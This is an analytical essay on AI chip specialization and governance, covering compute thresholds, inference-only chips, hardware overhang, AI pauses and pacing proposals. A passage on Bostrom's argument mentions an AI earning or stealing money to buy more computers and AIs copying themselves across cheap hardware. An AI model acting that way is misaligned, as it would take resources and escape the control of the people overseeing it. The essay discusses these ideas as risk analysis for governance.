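Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose AI models, because it rises with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They propose using it to select models for closer examination, then using evaluations to decide what safety measures each model needs.

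Most of this argument still holds for specialized chips, because a model's operation count doesn't depend on the chip. But specialization makes enforcement harder. When a run costs $140 million, regulators can keep track of the few developers who can afford it. If the cost falls to $14 million, regulators may have to find developers they have never heard of, who use fewer and less conspicuous chips.

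Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", took the opposite view the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better training methods and more computation at inference can make a small model more capable, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. She suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

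Hooker's point about inference has become stronger as chips like Jalapeño have made long reasoning cheaper. Heim and Koessler's proposal can accommodate it if regulators add other tests, but a model below the compute threshold may never get them. The threshold is therefore better at selecting the largest new models than at finding every risky one.

Lawmakers have already provided for changes to compute thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary, for example because hardware has become more efficient. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines the EU threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. California's definitions are due for annual updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In New York, a new state office must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any changes it recommends to the law.

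It is less obvious which way the limits should move. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, lawmakers would have to raise the limit from 10²⁶ to about 7 × 10²⁶ operations after five years to keep the price of crossing it at $140 million. But better algorithms also reduce the operations needed for a given capability. If that number halved every year, a limit that tracked capability would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ over the same period. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the limit if the law is meant for a small group of wealthy developers, but no reason to change it if the law is meant for models above a certain level of danger.

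Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to capture just 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable. However, once much larger models existed, the law would no longer cover a new model as capable as today's best, even if it were just as dangerous.

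### Favouring chips that can only run models

Governments could also treat inference chips more leniently than training chips. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) described hardware for training and inference as separate but overlapping markets. If exporters could sell inference-only chips freely, foreign customers could use AI without gaining the means to train leading models. Governments would need a reliable way to tell the two types of chip apart.

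Jalapeño would be a difficult case because it is programmable and training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference. Its emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic makes it poorly suited to training, but a determined owner might still write software to train on it in 8 bits. A hardwired chip gives much stronger assurance, because its owner can't rewrite the weights. Regulators could also check each model before a factory built it into chips. But if someone later found a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner could only make small adjustments or stop using the chip.

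A chip that can't train models can still help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters based on how well the attempts did. Inference chips can generate those attempts if they can load the updated parameters. A hardwired chip can't load them, but it can cheaply generate text to train a different model. New York's definition counts computing for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that includes generating text on separate inference chips.

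Some risks also come from running models, for instance when someone uses thousands of copies to search for security flaws. Free trade in inference chips would make this cheaper. The policy therefore suits a government that worries mainly about who can create new models. Hardwired chips fit the policy best if they contain only models the government is content to see in wide use. The independent laboratories that now check chips bound for China could test whether a chip can train models, but current US rules give exporters no advantage for chips that can't.

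## What specialization does to the hardware overhang argument

A better chip design alone is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in AI capability. The remaining gain for training chips is at most about 1.5x, which equals about five months of ordinary growth in the world's AI computing power. Factories would need a year or more to deliver it. Larger jumps could come from computing power that AI companies already own, if better software made more use of it or if the companies returned to full-speed development after a pause.

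### Where the idea comes from

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the argument at a conference in Munich in October 2010. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), they examined a common forecast of the time that hardware as powerful as the human brain would become cheap, and that programmers would probably write human-level AI within two decades after that.

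Sandberg's blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two possibilities. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and further growth will depend on making more hardware. If software limits AI, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, the resulting "hardware overhang" will let them run many copies of the system at once, or faster and larger versions. Human-level AI should therefore lead to gradual change if it comes early and a sharp jump if it comes late.

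Sandberg leaned towards thinking that software limited AI progress. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as much. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another.

Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software limits AI, the first human-level systems may run much faster than human minds. She and Luke Muehlhauser expanded this work into a 2012 book chapter. Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs that copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people.

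Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the idea in a more general formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because a system can improve by running on more of the machines that already exist. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, reconstructs the argument step by step. One participant found the case for a fast takeoff weak, arguing that an AI might earn or steal money to get more computers, but that this would matter mostly to a very small project, since a government-funded one would already have plenty.

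So far, AI has developed more like Sandberg's gradual case. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argued in March 2026 that there was little or no overhang, because researchers had found each breakthrough about as soon as hardware could support it.

### Three meanings of overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone writes the software. *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes several meanings, including the room the first human-level AI would have to find more efficient algorithms. According to a comment on AI Impacts' blog, people now less often use the term to mean that finished models are cheap to run.

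Three kinds of hardware overhang matter for specialized chips. An *installed overhang* exists when better software could get much more out of the hardware people already have. A *pause overhang* builds up when a law or agreement holds back AI development while the stock of hardware keeps growing. A *design overhang* exists when a much more efficient chip is possible and only the design is missing.

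The installed overhang partly results from how AI companies train models. A premise of the 2010 argument was that a hardware-limited AI would need a whole supercomputer to run, but training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level model could run millions of copies of it.

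The training run of 10²⁶ operations from the previous section gives a way to check this. Its cluster of 29,000 chips does about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, and the model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token:

1.16 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹²) = 5.8 million tokens per second

That is enough for 580,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Memory limits would reduce that number. In the earlier H100 example, text generation for 24 users reached only 6% of peak speed, compared with the 40% assumed here for training. At 6%, the cluster could run about 87,000 copies, which is still a very large workforce.

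Better software could also speed up training on existing chips. For example, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic makes it up to 4x faster. A leading company could also rent or buy more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably lies outside the leading labs. But Epoch AI expects these labs to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production.

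The chip industry used to have spare capacity. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, it made close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to AI chips. Most of that reserve is now gone. CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, reports that AI chip production is replacing electricity as the tightest limit on new computing power.

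### Four conditions for a design overhang

A sudden jump from better chip design requires four things:

1. A large specialization gain remains.
2. Companies can realize it quickly.
3. It applies to the AI systems that matter.
4. Nobody takes it earlier.

Bitcoin mining met all four conditions in 2012. ASICs offered 40 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, the fastest team needed seven and a half months to develop one, every miner computed the same function, and mining had until then been too small a business to pay for a custom chip. The hash rate jumped the following year. But the network drew perhaps 17 megawatts at the end of 2013, while the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. A few small chip orders could transform Bitcoin mining, whereas AI companies already compete for a large share of the world's most advanced chip production.

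AI chips already got their equivalent of Bitcoin's large gain from specialization when matrix units were added to GPUs. The remaining gain over the best GPU of the same generation is at most about 1.5x for training chips and general inference chips, and perhaps 2.5x to 4.5x for a chip with one model built in. Much larger gains appear only in simulations of small models.

A new algorithm could change this if it relied on operations that GPUs do badly, because a chip designed for it might gain 10x or more. However, the first systems to use the algorithm would run slowly on existing hardware, so other people would have time to notice them before the better chips arrived.

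A leading AI chip usually takes two to three years to develop, which is too long for a sudden jump. Hardwired chips are the main exception, since adapting a finished design to a new model might take only about six months.

The remaining gain from specialization is smallest for training chips, which help create more capable models. Inference chips let a company run more copies of a model or let each copy reason for longer. The most plausible design overhang would therefore come from a company that finishes a very capable model and builds it into hardwired chips.

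Even hardwired chips would probably produce a smaller jump than the energy figures suggest. Taalas's HC1 is about as large as a chip can be, and a Blackwell GPU consists of two chips of that size. The HC1 and the GPU generate roughly the same number of tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B, so the HC1's advantage per unit of silicon is only about 1.8x. The HC1 uses an older process, so its makers could use factories with less competition for capacity. But a hardwired chip can't run the next model. If the new AI systems quickly developed better successors, the scenario that worries people most, the chips could be out of date before they left the factory.

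An overhang requires that nobody takes the gain from specialization earlier, and this condition is the hardest to meet today. When the first ASICs appeared, all Bitcoin miners together earned about $70,000 a day. According to CNAS, five technology companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, mostly for AI. That is nearly $2 billion a day. If half of it goes to AI, a chip that saved 1% of that AI spending would save $3.5 billion a year, almost five times the $725 million design cost used earlier.

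Buyers already benefit from such gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6x, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x. New chips therefore improved capacity for this kind of work by about 1.8 times as much as their arithmetic speed alone would suggest. Because companies pick up these gains every year, the gains can't accumulate into a large overhang.

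Developers could still have overlooked a good hardware design, for instance because it doesn't suit today's software. But the reward for finding one is so large that they probably haven't missed many obvious ones.

### Gains as months of ordinary progress

A one-time gain is easier to judge next to the growth that would have happened anyway:

months of progress = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth)

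The growth rates in the first three rows below come from Epoch AI. The last row uses effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It has grown about 10x a year, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Compared with | Yearly growth | 1.5x gain | 2x gain | 10x gain | 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power | 2.6x | 5 months | 9 months | 29 months | 58 months |
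| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6x | 3 months | 5 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5x | 3 months | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Effective compute | 10x | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The 2.6x figure covers a single year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives average growth of about 3.3x a year since 2022. At that rate, a 2x gain would equal 7 months of growth. Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly additions were rising at roughly 6x a year, according to Epoch AI.

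A 2x gain from specialization would matter to companies, but they can also get increases of that size by building larger data centres. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as the largest known site in November 2026. A 10x gain would be much harder to match. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so getting ten times as much compute with the same chips would cost about $100 billion. A 100x gain would equal almost five years of growth, but the evidence on programmable AI chips does not suggest that one is available.

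These figures also assume that every chip improves at once, but a new design only helps chips made after it is ready. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and would normally have 260 a year later, with factories adding 160. If all the new chips are twice as good, they add 320, for a total of 420. That is 1.6 times the normal level, which puts the world 6 months ahead instead of 9. With a 1.5x gain, the lead after a year is about 3 months. Both leads would be smaller in practice, since chipmakers can't switch all their production to a new design immediately.

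### What happens to hardware during a pause

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that society would face several steps of progress at once when the pause ended. Chips would keep improving and data centres would keep growing in the meantime, so developers could then train much larger models straight away.

The size of that jump depends on what companies buy during the pause. This table assumes a one-year pause, no retired chips and the 2.6x growth rate.

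| Chip purchases during the pause | Installed computing power at the end | Growth stored up |
|---|---|---|
| They keep growing as before | 2.6x | 12 months |
| They add as much computing power as in the year before the pause | 1.6x | 6 months |
| They stop | 1x | None |

If purchases stopped for a year but designers carried on as before, a dollar would buy 1.49 times as much performance after the pause, assuming the recent improvement of 49% a year continued. That gain equals about 5 months of ordinary growth, and developers would still have to buy and install the chips.

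During a pause, investment in AI chips is unlikely to stop completely or to continue unchanged, since companies buy the chips expecting to earn money from better AI. In a reply printed with *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht says that a pause would badly hurt a market driven by investment in new data centres, and that companies would turn some of their hardware to other uses. He also expects developers to look for ways to build advanced AI with less hardware, possibly in countries that don't take part in the pause. A pause could thus leave less hardware waiting but still lead to a loss of control over how people use it.

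A slump might also change which chips get made. An article in Fortune (2025) urges the chip industry to prepare for weaker AI demand by finding other markets and cutting the cost of advanced chips. It recommends reconfigurable hardware, open-source design tools and shared factories for smaller companies. These changes would make specialized chips affordable for many more tasks, including AI after the pause.

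Governments can limit chip production or data centres as part of the pause. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026 would place a moratorium on data centre construction and restrict chip exports. Leicht objects that existing hardware could still be concentrated abroad and that supply chains would eventually move.

These limits matter more the longer a pause lasts. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau describes Plan A, a proposal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, track chips and monitor data centres. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year from 2027 to 2040, it would rise about 180-fold, and the $140 million training run in the previous section would cost less than $1 million. If performance per dollar took twice as long to double, it would still rise 13-fold. Inspectors who looked only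 for today's large data centres would then miss many dangerous projects.

Specialization can make a pause overhang smaller. Companies barred from training new models still have a reason to run their existing ones cheaply, and hardwired chips become a safer investment when those models stay unchanged for a year or more. Factories that make hardwired chips have less capacity for chips that can train. When the pause ends, the hardwired chips can keep serving customers with the old models but can't run a new one.

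Supporters of a pause also question how much an overhang matters. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that the speed-up from taking humans out of AI research will be far larger than the one from an overhang. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt, respond in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their 2025 book. They point out that once a large training run ends, its hardware can run many copies of the model, with or without a pause. They also doubt that exposing society to steadily smarter AI is a good way to learn how to make it safe.

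A pause overhang can at most return hardware to the level it would have reached without the pause. The case against pausing therefore depends on how dangerous a sudden change would be and whether people would waste the extra time. There is little historical evidence on how sudden the change would be. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarizes a search for similar cases in other technologies that found no clear example.

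### Hardware in the 2026 pacing proposals

Since September 2026, the debate in the United States has moved from pausing AI to "pacing" it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies should slow capability improvements without halting training. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) finds pacing more promising than a pause because a pause risks a restart from a worse position, while pacing lets governments adjust the speed as they go.

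Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. If total AI computing power grows 2.6x a year, it rises by 17% to 27% in that time, so little hardware would accumulate during one wait. Anthropic has also delayed a large training run by six weeks, and at the same growth rate the total rises by about 12% over such a delay.

Amodei's critics worry more that such measures are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that the 60- to 90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months. He projects that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an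 international slowdown.

On hardware, Amodei mainly wants to restrict China's supply of chips. He asks the US to keep its export controls firm, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If Chinese companies alone obtained a 1.5x gain from better chip design and replaced all their hardware, the US would still have about six times as much.

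A proposal from two of Lifland's colleagues could create a much larger overhang. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, with independent auditors checking their figures. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect that to be enough, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

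In one example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research. Under the cap, chips not used for this research stay installed and busy with other work. If the cap ended overnight, the company could increase the computing power for this research 4.3-fold, which is equal to 18 months of ordinary growth and far more than any likely gain from a better training chip. The overhang would be smaller if the company served its customers with chips that can't be used for research, such as hardwired ones.

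Better chips also loosen a cap set as a percentage of computing power, because a company that doubles its total can double the amount it uses for capabilities research and stay at 15%. Larsen and Dean plan to convert different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, so their auditors would face the same problem of rating chips as export officials do.

### AI that improves its own hardware

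AI could also design better chips, and those chips could run more AI to design even better ones. If this feedback loop were fast and chips had a lot of room to improve, a design overhang could appear and disappear within a few years.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, expects AI to speed up technology in general. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in software if AI automated AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* equates three years of recent progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute and six years with a millionfold increase. The millionfold increase could turn 30,000 AI researchers at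 the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones.

Chip design has much less room for improvement than software if factories and transistors stay the same. Current evidence supports a gain of about 1.5x for training. Dally's estimate of about 10x is a reasonable upper figure, and it partly depends on models that tolerate less precise arithmetic. These gains correspond to 2 and 12 months of growth in effective compute, compared with 72 months for the millionfold software gain. Much larger gains would require better transistors and therefore new factory processes.

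Each cycle of the chip loop is also slow. In the 13 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and first use, total AI computing power grows about 2.8x at the current rate. A new chip with a 1.5x advantage would add to that growth but not dominate it. And if software took AI through six years of progress in one year, chips designed at the start would arrive after most of that progress had happened.

Chip design would matter more in a slower takeoff, because several generations of chips could build on one another. AI would also have time to help with factories, memory and electricity, which currently limit the gains from a good design.

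The fastest feedback comes from using AI to improve the programs that run on existing chips. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, says AI companies have for years used their models to make calculations on their chips more efficient, which he counts among the mundane uses of AI in AI development. OpenAI's AI-written programs for Jalapeño gained at least 1.5x on selected parts of a model. If a company achieved that gain across all its work, it could install the new programs on every compatible chip within days and move ahead by 5 months of ordinary growth. The same gain from a new chip design would put it only about 3 months ahead after a full year of production.
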